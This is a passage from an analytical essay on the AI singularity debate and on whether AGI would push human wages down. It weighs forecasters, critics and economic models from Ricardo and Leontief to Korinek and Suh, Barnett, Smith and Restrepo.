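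*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes similar attempts by several teams. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900. He then described to it physical effects that scientists of the time could observe, and the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the phrases of old physics texts without connecting the ideas. Another team trained a model on material from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because misdated documents had slipped into the training data.

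*LLMs can't jump* (Tom Zahavy, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect language models to fail at discoveries like Einstein's. Zahavy distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which finds patterns in many cases. Einstein had very little data that conflicted with Newton, so there was no large pattern to find by induction. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have done the deductions once it had Einstein's premises, but that it has no mechanism for the "jump" to the premises.

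A model that passed Hassabis's test without leaked knowledge would refute Zahavy and show a rare kind of originality. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and the model might simply be weak. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed the same test, so a machine could fail it and still be able to do most people's jobs.

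Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower standard that is closer to ordinary work. His "Minimal AGI" is a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, and in November 2026 he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A single task that most people can do and the machine can't would show that it isn't Minimal AGI. But nobody has a complete list of such tasks, so passing every test would show only that the testers hadn't found a task it failed. And a machine that only matches typical people would not have surpassed human intelligence.

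Nordhaus's threshold, economic growth above 20% a year, is easier to check. But statisticians could confirm that growth had passed it only afterward, and machines might surpass people years before economic growth accelerated.

### Why high scores and everyday failures go together

A person who passes a law exam can usually also read a map, notice a misfiled letter and remember what a client said last week, so examiners don't test those abilities. They can't assume a machine has them, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in something built differently, as Pinker's car rating illustrates.

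The way developers train language models also makes their abilities uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how a model first learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers then have it practise tasks whose results a computer can score. How well it performs a task therefore depends on how much text and scoring exist for that task, and only loosely on how hard people find it. A model can also predict well without understanding what it predicts. In July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave a model several virtual planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but, as 张 reports, produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each system.

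A model with the right skills can still be too unreliable for long tasks. An assistant that gets each step of an errand right 99% of the time and doesn't notice its mistakes will finish a 100-step errand without error only 37% of the time. One that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed 90% of the time. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two assistants, although only one is much use. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

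In work without a clear right answer, the gap can be wide even for the best models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that frontier agents had produced in an open-ended trial. That same year, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

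### Imagination, autonomy and apocalypse

Some critics grant that the singularity is clear enough to discuss but argue that it won't happen. Pinker wrote in 2008 that being able to visualise a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". He listed futures imagined in his childhood that never came about, including domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. In 2022 he added the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which is physically possible but would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit.

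Aaronson replied that people have also imagined too little. A 19th-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations, since each of those was hard enough alone. The sceptic would have been right about the difficulty, but such devices now exist. Aaronson also saw no reason to think the brain is near any physical limit, since it has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy.

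Pinker's principle is sound and refutes any argument that rests on a vivid story, but it doesn't answer an argument from measurements. People predicted jet-pack commuting without data showing that the range of jet packs had grown steadily for decades. The forecasts drawn from computing power or task length do extend measured trends, so anyone who rejects them has to explain why those trends will stop or why they measure the wrong thing.

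Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, denies that the singularity is inevitable, because technology does not create itself: "It's not an autonomous process." He is right that people choose to fund, build and buy technology, which means they could stop. But a few competing companies can make choices that nobody outside them can reverse, so the outcome could be hard to avoid even though people caused it. Lanier also argues that believing in human agency lets a society build an economy where people earn their own way, which is a reason to want him to be right but not evidence that he is.

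The philosopher John Gray compared the singularity with myths of the apocalypse, whose believers expect a single event to interrupt history and transform the world. A participant in a dialogue published by Gizmodo similarly complained that people treat the singularity as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. The comparison is about why people find the idea attractive, and it doesn't show that the idea is false, because a belief can satisfy a religious longing and also be correct. Physicists who warned in the early 1940s of a weapon that could destroy a city in an instant also sounded apocalyptic, but they were right.

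Gray's comparison does give a reason to discount forecasters' confidence, especially in their dates. People who long to see a great event tend to place it within their own lifetimes. Good chose 1978, when he would be 61, and Kurzweil chose 2045, when he will be 97 if he is still alive.

### How the forecasts have turned out

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines in 1978 | Wrong |
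| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the 20th century | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Wrong, though the hardware arrived |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Right that it would not come before 2005; otherwise open |
| Moravec, 1998: human-level AI by 2040, far beyond human by 2050 | Open |
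| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Open |

All of these forecasts of machine intelligence whose dates have passed were too early. Moravec's error is the most instructive. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is Restrepo's low estimate for a human brain, but nobody had software that could make it think like one. Any date based on the price of computing could be wrong for the same reason.

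Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks much less eccentric than it once did. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked technologists when computers would be as capable as human brains, and their answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017). Legg now thinks Minimal AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2029, although Legg works for a company that sells AI.

Sceptics have made their own mistakes. In June 2022 Pinker said that GPT-3, an early language model, was built to extend text rather than express intentions, which was why nobody used it to answer email or write legal briefs. ChatGPT appeared that November, and people were soon using it for both. In July 2022 he wrote that cars which drive better than people appeared to be "years if not decades away". By November 2026 driverless cars from the American company Waymo were giving more than half a million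 rides a week, according to Fortune, and Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Only the shorter end of Pinker's estimate was a fair guess. But that same month California barred the cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure, so he was right that the task is harder than it looks.

Shortly after publishing his 2024 book on the subject, Marcus told Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". METR's time horizons have since grown from under an hour to about a working week. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, recorded at a 2026 conference, he argued that companies had quietly added symbolic methods, the explicit rules and programs used in older AI. If that is true, his claim about pure language models may still hold.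 It was misleading, though, as a forecast of what AI companies would achieve.

In 2006, Douglas Hofstadter didn't rule out a singularity but thought it was far off. Aaronson reports that by June 2022 Hofstadter was still more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities but was "terrified" of how powerful its successors would become, and ChatGPT moved him further from his published position.

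In 2022, Aaronson wrote that he would look for whether larger language models could produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses, and that people would know by the end of the decade. By 2026, language models had produced original proofs.

### AI as normal technology

A sceptic can accept all this progress and still doubt that it will transform society suddenly. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the term to reject the picture of AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent entity.

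The view of AI as a normal technology rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before most rearranged their buildings to use them well. Similarly, a hospital or law firm has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before a more capable model makes much difference. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had warmed to the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. The view never depended on AI failing to improve, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it.

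In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and colleagues update the argument by sorting opinions according to how seriously people take AI's power and how seriously they take the obstacles between that power and its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster, instead of assuming that AI will make them unnecessary or that nothing can change. They also have something to promote, since the essay announces their new research organisation.

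Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the normal-technology view is correct unless there is some break with the past, such as AI that recursively improves itself. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On this view, a sudden singularity is unlikely but not impossible.

The main reply is that AI workers may not need existing organisations to adapt. The benefits of electric motors depended on factory managers adapting, but an AI system might do the managing itself. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear any reason why AI couldn't do whatever a person can, including managing other AIs. If AI struggles with a task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. A new firm staffed by AI would have no old procedures to change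 and nobody to retrain, so it could take customers from rivals that were slower to reorganise.

There are early signs of something like this. Kahn cites an analysis of US census data that found the number of one-person firms has risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. The analysts credit AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. These firms still have a person in charge, though, and a count of firms doesn't show how much they produce or whether they are displacing anyone.

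theahura's argument also puts the burden of proof on the doubters, and a lack of reasons why AI couldn't do something is weak evidence that it soon will. Another critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Like Gray's comparison, that is a point about motive.

The reply holds only for delays that arise inside a firm. AI-run firms could avoid those caused by habit, training and office politics, which account for much of the lag in ordinary business. But a drug company with no human employees would still need a regulator's permission to sell its drug, and would have to wait to see what happened to the patients in its trials.

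## The case that human labour would lose its value

Regulators and clinical trials may delay when machines can replace people, but they don't determine what people would earn afterwards. The argument that human work would then be worth very little relies on ordinary economics, and part of that argument is two centuries old.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, believed for most of his career that labour-saving machines were good for everyone. If a machine put stocking makers out of work, he reasoned, the money that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire people to make something else. He withdrew this view in a chapter he added to the 1821 edition of his main book, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious" to workers as a class.

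Ricardo gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which covers the next year's wages and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages, a fall of 58%. With the machine's help, the remaining workers produce enough to keep his profit at £2,000, so he loses nothing by the change.

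A machine can protect the profit a capitalist cares about even as the total output workers depend on falls by half. Ricardo also argued that if workers had no money, nobody would buy the goods they used to buy, and producers would switch to making whatever people with money wanted.

David Ricardo still didn't want to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to show how machines could harm workers, but he thought real inventions came gradually. He expected cheaper goods to let owners save more, and their savings to eventually employ as many people as before. He also argued that a country that resisted machines would only drive its capital abroad. These arguments relied on the premise that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", nor built without them. AGI with robots would make that premise false.

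### Leontief's horses

In another of Ricardo's examples, a farmer replaces fifty labourers because their food would keep horses that earn him more. By the late 20th century, horses had lost their work too. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) warned that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important on farms until tractors replaced them all.

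The figures usually quoted with Leontief's comparison of workers to horses are not his own. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives 21.5 million horses and mules in the United States in 1900, a peak of 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960. Leontief pointed out that a farmer couldn't have kept his horses competitive by feeding them less. Cheaper horses might have delayed the switch to tractors, but tractors kept improving until, as Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) puts it, an additional horse was not worth its feed and care.

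The comparison with horses shows that workers who have kept their value through earlier technological change can still lose it later. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways and the telegraph were spreading. Someone in 1900 could have used that record to dismiss any worry about engines. The forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history* concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment after AGI. That is correct, but it shows only that such unemployment is possible. Once engines could pull and carry, there was almost no other work for horses. People have always been able to move to other work, so the comparison fits only if machines can do that work too.

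Leontief's horses also show that rising output per worker does not prove that employers need workers. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) divides the harvest by the number of horses left on farms. As tractors took over, this output per horse rose steadily, even though horses were becoming a worse bargain every year.

Leontief knew it mattered that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) reports his joke that horses with votes might have won "the necessary appropriation from Congress". He also described a prosperous Iowa farm family who earned no more in wages than fifty years earlier but lived far better because they owned the machinery. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), replied that about 90% of such a family's neighbours had left farming over that period. Brynjolfsson and McAfee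 add that people can revolt, and that they enjoy being served, taught and entertained by other people.

Most of these differences concern how people could live without selling their labour. A share in a robot company pays a dividend whether or not its owner could find a job. Voters could raise wages by banning certain machines, but the machines would still be cheaper than human workers. Only people's preference for human company gives the work itself a value that machines can't match.

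Leontief's forecast was wrong. American unemployment was above 10% when he published a similar warning in September 1982, and he thought it was rising from one business cycle to the next. Unemployment has since fallen to 5.5% or lower several times. Taylor thinks Leontief went wrong because he hardly considered the new industries that technology creates.

### Why a machine that can do everything is different

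Machines have usually taken over part of a job and made the rest of it more valuable. Suppose an accountant spends an hour adding up a client's figures and an hour giving advice, and charges $100 for both, or $50 an hour. If a computer does the adding instantly, each client takes her only an hour. Even if competition pushes her price down to $70, she earns $70 an hour. If the number of clients doesn't grow, some accountants will have to change jobs, but other work is available.

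If a later machine also gives the advice, she has no job left. She could look for a new occupation, as displaced workers did in the past, but a machine that can do every task can do that work too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old mental steps. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, decides what result is wanted, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of those things long before the job existed. A machine that had mastered every such step could do a new job as soon as it was created.

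The price of machine work puts a ceiling on wages. Suppose a machine does as much in an hour as a person and costs $2 an hour to rent, including electricity. No employer who cares only about the result will pay a person more than $2 an hour. If food and a room cost $40 a day, a person working eight hours needs $5 an hour to cover them. Working longer doesn't solve the problem, because earning $40 would take 20 hours. Skill helps only a little, because someone who works twice as fast as the machine can still charge only $4 an hour, and each improvement in the machine lowers that figure.

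The most an employer would pay a person for work a machine can do is the price of renting the machine. While machines are scarce, that price may be far above the cost of building one. If there were only enough computing power for a tenth of the work that AI could do, employers would bid up its price until using it cost as much as hiring a person for the same work. Korinek and Suh show how wages then fall as firms build more computers. Wages recover only if people have other tasks to move to.

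The cost of living could also fall, since cheap machine labour would make food and housing cheaper to produce. If it fell to $1.50 an hour in the example, a wage of $2 would be enough. So whether people can live on their pay depends on whether the things they need get cheaper as fast as the machines that compete with them.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh model how wages change on the way to that point. They break all work into small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs. Walking over rough ground ranks higher than adding up a column of figures, even though people find walking easy. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises exponentially. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one does little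 to make up for a shortage of another.

Automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers them by crowding displaced workers into those tasks. In a model where one unit of capital does as much as one worker on any task that machines can do, labour stays scarce only while capital per worker is greater than the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. When machines can do 80% of tasks, that ratio is 80 to 20, so the economy needs more than four units of capital per worker to keep labour scarce. At 95%, it needs more than 19. With less capital than that, some people end up doing work that machines also do, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

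Wages can drop abruptly. In one illustration, the economy has ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines reach 91%. Wages are then back to what they would have been without automation, although output has grown elevenfold.

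More saving can prevent this, because new capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Who wins depends partly on how many very complex tasks there are. If the supply never runs out, the outcome turns on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

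| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year, the maximum |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| more than 18% | none, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers until it outpaces saving. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, as the finite size of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save.

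Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was five to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people falls by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year |
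| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything; output ends up growing by 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Wages collapse after about three years, and rapid growth starts sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse early, then start rising again around year nine |

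*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) traces the differences between these outcomes to the complexity of tasks and the speed of progress in AI. Nobody has measured how complex most human tasks are in this sense, so the model can't predict which scenario will occur.

In the simulations, the wage collapses from about 1.4 units, the level implied by the starting values, to 0.5, a fall of 64%. A worker on $30 an hour would end up on about $11 and stay there while the economy grew by 18% a year. That would be a disaster for many households, but it is not obviously below subsistence. The model includes no cost of living, so it cannot show whether people could survive on the lower wage.

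When Korinek and Suh let skill vary between workers, a shrinking minority who can still do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone whom machines have overtaken earns only what a unit of capital does. A government could avoid the collapse in wages by holding back automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start doing so in year 14, and wages would keep rising. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

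Even full automation need not keep wages low permanently. The simulations hold general productivity constant, but if machines also do research, productivity rises and wages rise with it, even after they have fallen to the return on capital. In one version of the model, output and wages both approach infinity in finite time. Limited supplies of anything that research and saving can't produce more of, such as land, work against this rise. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter, but they have no model that combines them.

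### When machines compete for land and energy

Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply to their business-as-usual scenario and let its owners receive 10% of income. Wages grow forever in the original scenario, but with this change they peak after about ten years. By year 25 labour is no longer scarce, even though some tasks always require people. The fixed resource makes each new machine less productive than the last, so people stop adding capital and automation outpaces capital growth.

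A standard formula shows how AI could lower wages and raise the cost of living through higher land rents. Suppose output equals A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1, where A is the level of technology, L is human and machine labour, K is other capital and W is land. The exponents are only illustrative. If AI multiplies labour and capital by 1,000 on the same land, output grows about 500-fold. The wage, which is labour's marginal product, falls by about half. The rent on an acre grows about 500-fold, because 1,000 times as much labour and capital competes for it.

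Suppose a worker earned $40 a day before the change, and the land needed for their food and room rented for $2 a day. The wage is now $20 a day, and the same land rents for about $1,000. Machines need electricity and space, and a landowner can put solar panels or a data centre on a wheat field. Technology that raises all output equally doesn't close this gap, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People would need ways to live on much less land, such as higher-yielding crops or taller buildings.

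For most of history before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farming improved, which pushed wages down towards subsistence. Wages couldn't stay below that level, because people starved and labour became scarce again. Machines that can do all human work would remove this floor. Wages could then fall to about the cost of running a machine, which may be much less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

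### Barnett's estimates

Matthew Barnett guessed in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025) that there was about a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and about a two-in-three chance before 2125. He used "AGI" to mean technology that can replace people in every task, including physical work and tasks that don't exist yet.

Barnett argued that, in the near term, AI workers could multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require enormous planning and a slow permitting process. If many more workers shared the same railways and factories, each would add less to output. Barnett called this version of the argument imprecise, because AI could also build infrastructure faster and speed up research. He thought wages might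 well rise for many years after AGI arrived.

His long-term argument assumes that some essential resources are fixed and that technological progress has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would lower wages. This calculation shows that growth must end eventually, but not that it will end soon. A century of 1% growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7. The long-term argument therefore supports the 2125 figure only if AI accelerates innovation enough to bring technology close to its physical limits within a hundred years.

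The percentages are Barnett's personal judgment, not the output of a model. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period when nobody trusts AI to manage or govern. They cover only wages. People could still live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity, and Barnett was optimistic overall, although he did not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) went further in *Life after work*, a post for their company Mechanize, predicting that full automation would probably make most people "vastly better off" even as wages collapsed.

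### Automation that pays for itself

If machines replaced workers too quickly, the collapse in wages could leave too little money to build more machines, because workers' savings help to pay for them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, October 2026) works out when this constraint would stop applying. Its model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but which people can own and multiply like a machine.

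Breakaway occurs when the savings from capital and artificial labour cover the whole cost of maintaining the automated system and extending it to new tasks. Suppose an economy's income is $120 billion, of which capital earns $40 billion, artificial labour $20 billion and people $60 billion. The owners of capital and artificial labour save 40% of their combined $60 billion, or $24 billion, and workers save 10% of theirs, or $6 billion. If automation costs $28 billion a year, it still depends on workers' savings. If $15 billion of income then moves from people to artificial labour, owners' savings rise to $30 billion, which is enough to fund automation without workers' savings.

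Total income did not grow in this example, and Edhan and Hellman show that breakaway can be sustainable even if a further step in automation lowers output, as long as the shift of income towards owners raises their savings by more than the extra cost. Breakaway can also reverse if each new step costs more than the savings it adds. The model gives a threshold for breakaway, but it can't be used to predict when an economy would reach it because it has no estimates of real saving rates or automation costs.

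The threshold can be reached before machines do everything, and without workers becoming poorer. With everything else fixed, more artificial labour reduces people's total pay only if it is a close enough substitute for human labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between the two exceeds one divided by capital's share of income. In the example, capital receives a third of income, so the elasticity would have to be above three. Below that, more artificial labour raises people's pay even as it makes their savings unnecessary.

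As machines approach full automation, total pay can fall towards zero even if the remaining jobs still pay well. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a set of core tasks and assume that a person keeps the job until machines can do all of them. If machines can do 95% of tasks and each job has ten core tasks chosen at random, about 40% of jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99% of tasks, fewer than 10% of jobs do. The people in those jobs might earn as much as before, or more, while nearly everyone else would have no paid work.

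## The case that people would still be paid for their work

Economists who expect people to go on earning usually rely on one of two possibilities. An employer who could replace a worker might have a better use for the machine, or a customer might prefer to deal with a person. Edhan and Hellman instead assume that people lose a job once machines can do every part of it.

### When there are not enough AIs to go round

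The economics blogger Noah Smith accepts in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) that AI may one day be better than people at everything. He argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, provided something limits the number of AIs without also limiting people.

In Smith's example, an AI produces $1,000 of value in an hour of seeing patients or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour of seeing patients. If there is only one AI and it sees the patients, the hour produces $1,000. If it does engineering while the human doctor sees the patients, the hour produces $2,200. It is therefore more valuable to leave medicine to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

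The doctor's pay depends on how scarce AIs are. An AI can deliver in 12 minutes the $200 worth of care that takes her an hour. A clinic that cares only about the result will pay her no more for that hour than 12 minutes of AI time would cost.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Price of 12 minutes | Most a clinic would pay the doctor for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200, the value of her care |
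| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $5 | $1 | $1 |

In the bottom row, she still has a comparative advantage at medicine, but she earns only $1 an hour from it. If she needs $5 an hour to live, her wage is enough only if AI time costs at least $25 an hour.

One objection is that, as in Korinek and Suh's model, firms will push the price of AI time down towards the cost of building and running another AI. Smith replies that the world's compute is finite at any moment, however fast it grows. He also expects the value of AI's best uses to keep rising, because people in a society with more AI will be richer and want more from it. He adds that chip production is hard to expand because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

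For most of the history of computing, computation became cheaper as it became more abundant. In a June 2026 conversation with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the number of transistors had grown more than a trillionfold while computing's share of the economy had shrunk. One of them, Philip Trammell, who wrote the Forethought essay on human labour as a luxury, suggested a gloomy reading of Moore's law, in which people run out of good uses for computation so fast that its value halves every 18 months. AI may be changing this. Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available, because smarter models had made computing more useful.

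A high price for compute protects workers only if people don't also need the resource that limits AI. Smith concedes that if that resource were energy or land, AI's owners could outbid everyone else for it, so he favours laws that restrict data centres. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith relies too heavily on the theory of comparative advantage, because its simplifying assumptions would not hold under strong AI.

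### Wages set by the price of compute

Smith's argument leaves open where the price of compute would settle. Restrepo answers this with a model that assumes every job can be done with some finite amount of compute and that compute grows without limit. The amount needed for a particular job could be so large that nobody would bother to automate it. The jobs include physical work, which computers would do by controlling machinery.

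Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that output can't keep growing without. As output grows forever, either the amount of this work or its price also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity, at a bounded price, while the rest of the economy grows forever. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may belong here.

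Comparative advantage does not imply that machines would leave some of the bottlenecks to people. Suppose that machines grow all the food and people produce all the power. If compute increases a thousandfold, there will be much more food but no more electricity, and the shortage of electricity will hold back growth. Electricity will become so expensive that it is profitable to move some compute into producing it. The same thing happens at every bottleneck, so machines end up working on all of them, though people may work alongside them.

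From then on, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. Suppose a nurse can either write up records, which a machine could do with one unit of compute, or lift and wash patients, which would take 50. If an extra unit of compute adds $1 an hour to output, she would earn $1 an hour for the records and $50 an hour for the patient care.

In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

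Output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the compute in machines, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. Restrepo's model assumes that doubling all the inputs doubles output. An economy with twice the compute can therefore run twice as many farms, power stations and laboratories, and A stays the same however abundant compute becomes. This is why wages don't fall to nothing. It is also why output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, without any other kind of technical progress.

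Workers receive A × H, so labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). Suppose that replacing everyone would take 100 units of compute and that each unit adds $1 billion a year.

| Compute in machines | Total output | Workers' pay | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| 900 units (9 times the human equivalent) | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| 99,900 units (999 times) | $100,000 billion | $100 billion | 0.1% |

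Output in the last row is a hundred times what it is in the row above. None of the increase goes to workers, but their wages don't fall.

People in supplementary work keep their jobs because they earn less than it would cost to replace them. If replacing a potter takes $60,000 of compute a year and potters earn $35,000, no firm will spend compute on pottery, but firms will if customers bid potters' pay above $60,000. This job security would be uncomfortable, because it lasts only as long as the worker is cheaper than the compute. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this argument as a forecast that most work will stay human, but Restrepo only raises the possibility that much of it may.

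### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than before it. Suppose the average worker used to produce and earn $50,000 a year. After AGI arrives, a thousand people with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce move to a "no-AGI zone" and go back to working the old way. Together they produce $50 million a year, as they would have before.

The rest of the economy loses whatever these people were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the average wage had fallen to $30,000, that loss would be only $30 million, and the move would raise total output by $20 million. But Restrepo assumes that competition already makes total output as large as possible, so this gain is impossible. The average wage must therefore be at least $50,000.

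The proof applies only to the average wage, so translators' wages could fall a lot if electricians' wages rose enough. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if people and machines compete for other resources. Suppose that the thousand people need farmland that AGI firms would rent for $40 million a year. Moving them then costs the rest of the economy $70 million and yields only $50 million, so an average wage of $30,000 is possible.

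Restrepo expects any such loss to be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He shows that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise. In the example they come to $70 million, compared with $50 million in wages before. The increase would benefit a farmer who owns the land but not a worker who rents a flat.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, doubt that workers are safe. They point out that growth may depend on things that neither labour nor compute can readily make, such as rare earth minerals. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, when machines already do part of workers' jobs today. People who wanted to go on working as they do now would have to take their computers into the zone, and AGI could have made computing more expensive.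 Thompson and colleagues cite historical research by David Autor and Thompson, which found that wages fall when automation mainly takes over workers' most expert tasks.

### Gradual and sudden losses

Even if wages end up higher on average, individual workers could do badly during the transition. Restrepo describes two extreme paths, depending on whether compute or know-how limits automation.

A group of specialists might earn $80,000 a year for work that compute will eventually do for $20,000. If compute is scarce, developers may know how to automate the job long before automating it saves money. At first the compute costs $150,000. When it falls to $80,000, firms start using machines, and the specialists' pay then falls gradually with the price of compute. They have years to adjust, and total wages across the economy rise throughout.

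If know-how is scarce, then compute is already cheap and the specialists earn $80,000 only because nobody has worked out how to automate the last of their tasks. Once somebody does, firms adopt the method immediately and pay drops to about $20,000. Until then, the workers who are hardest to replace may earn a large premium. Lichtenberg likens this to the pay of data-centre builders, who earn about 32% more than other construction workers. But a building boom would raise their pay even if AGI were not coming.

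Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two paths, because tasks differ enormously in how much compute they need. They also think the transition could last so long that it matters more than the final state. Processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. They cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

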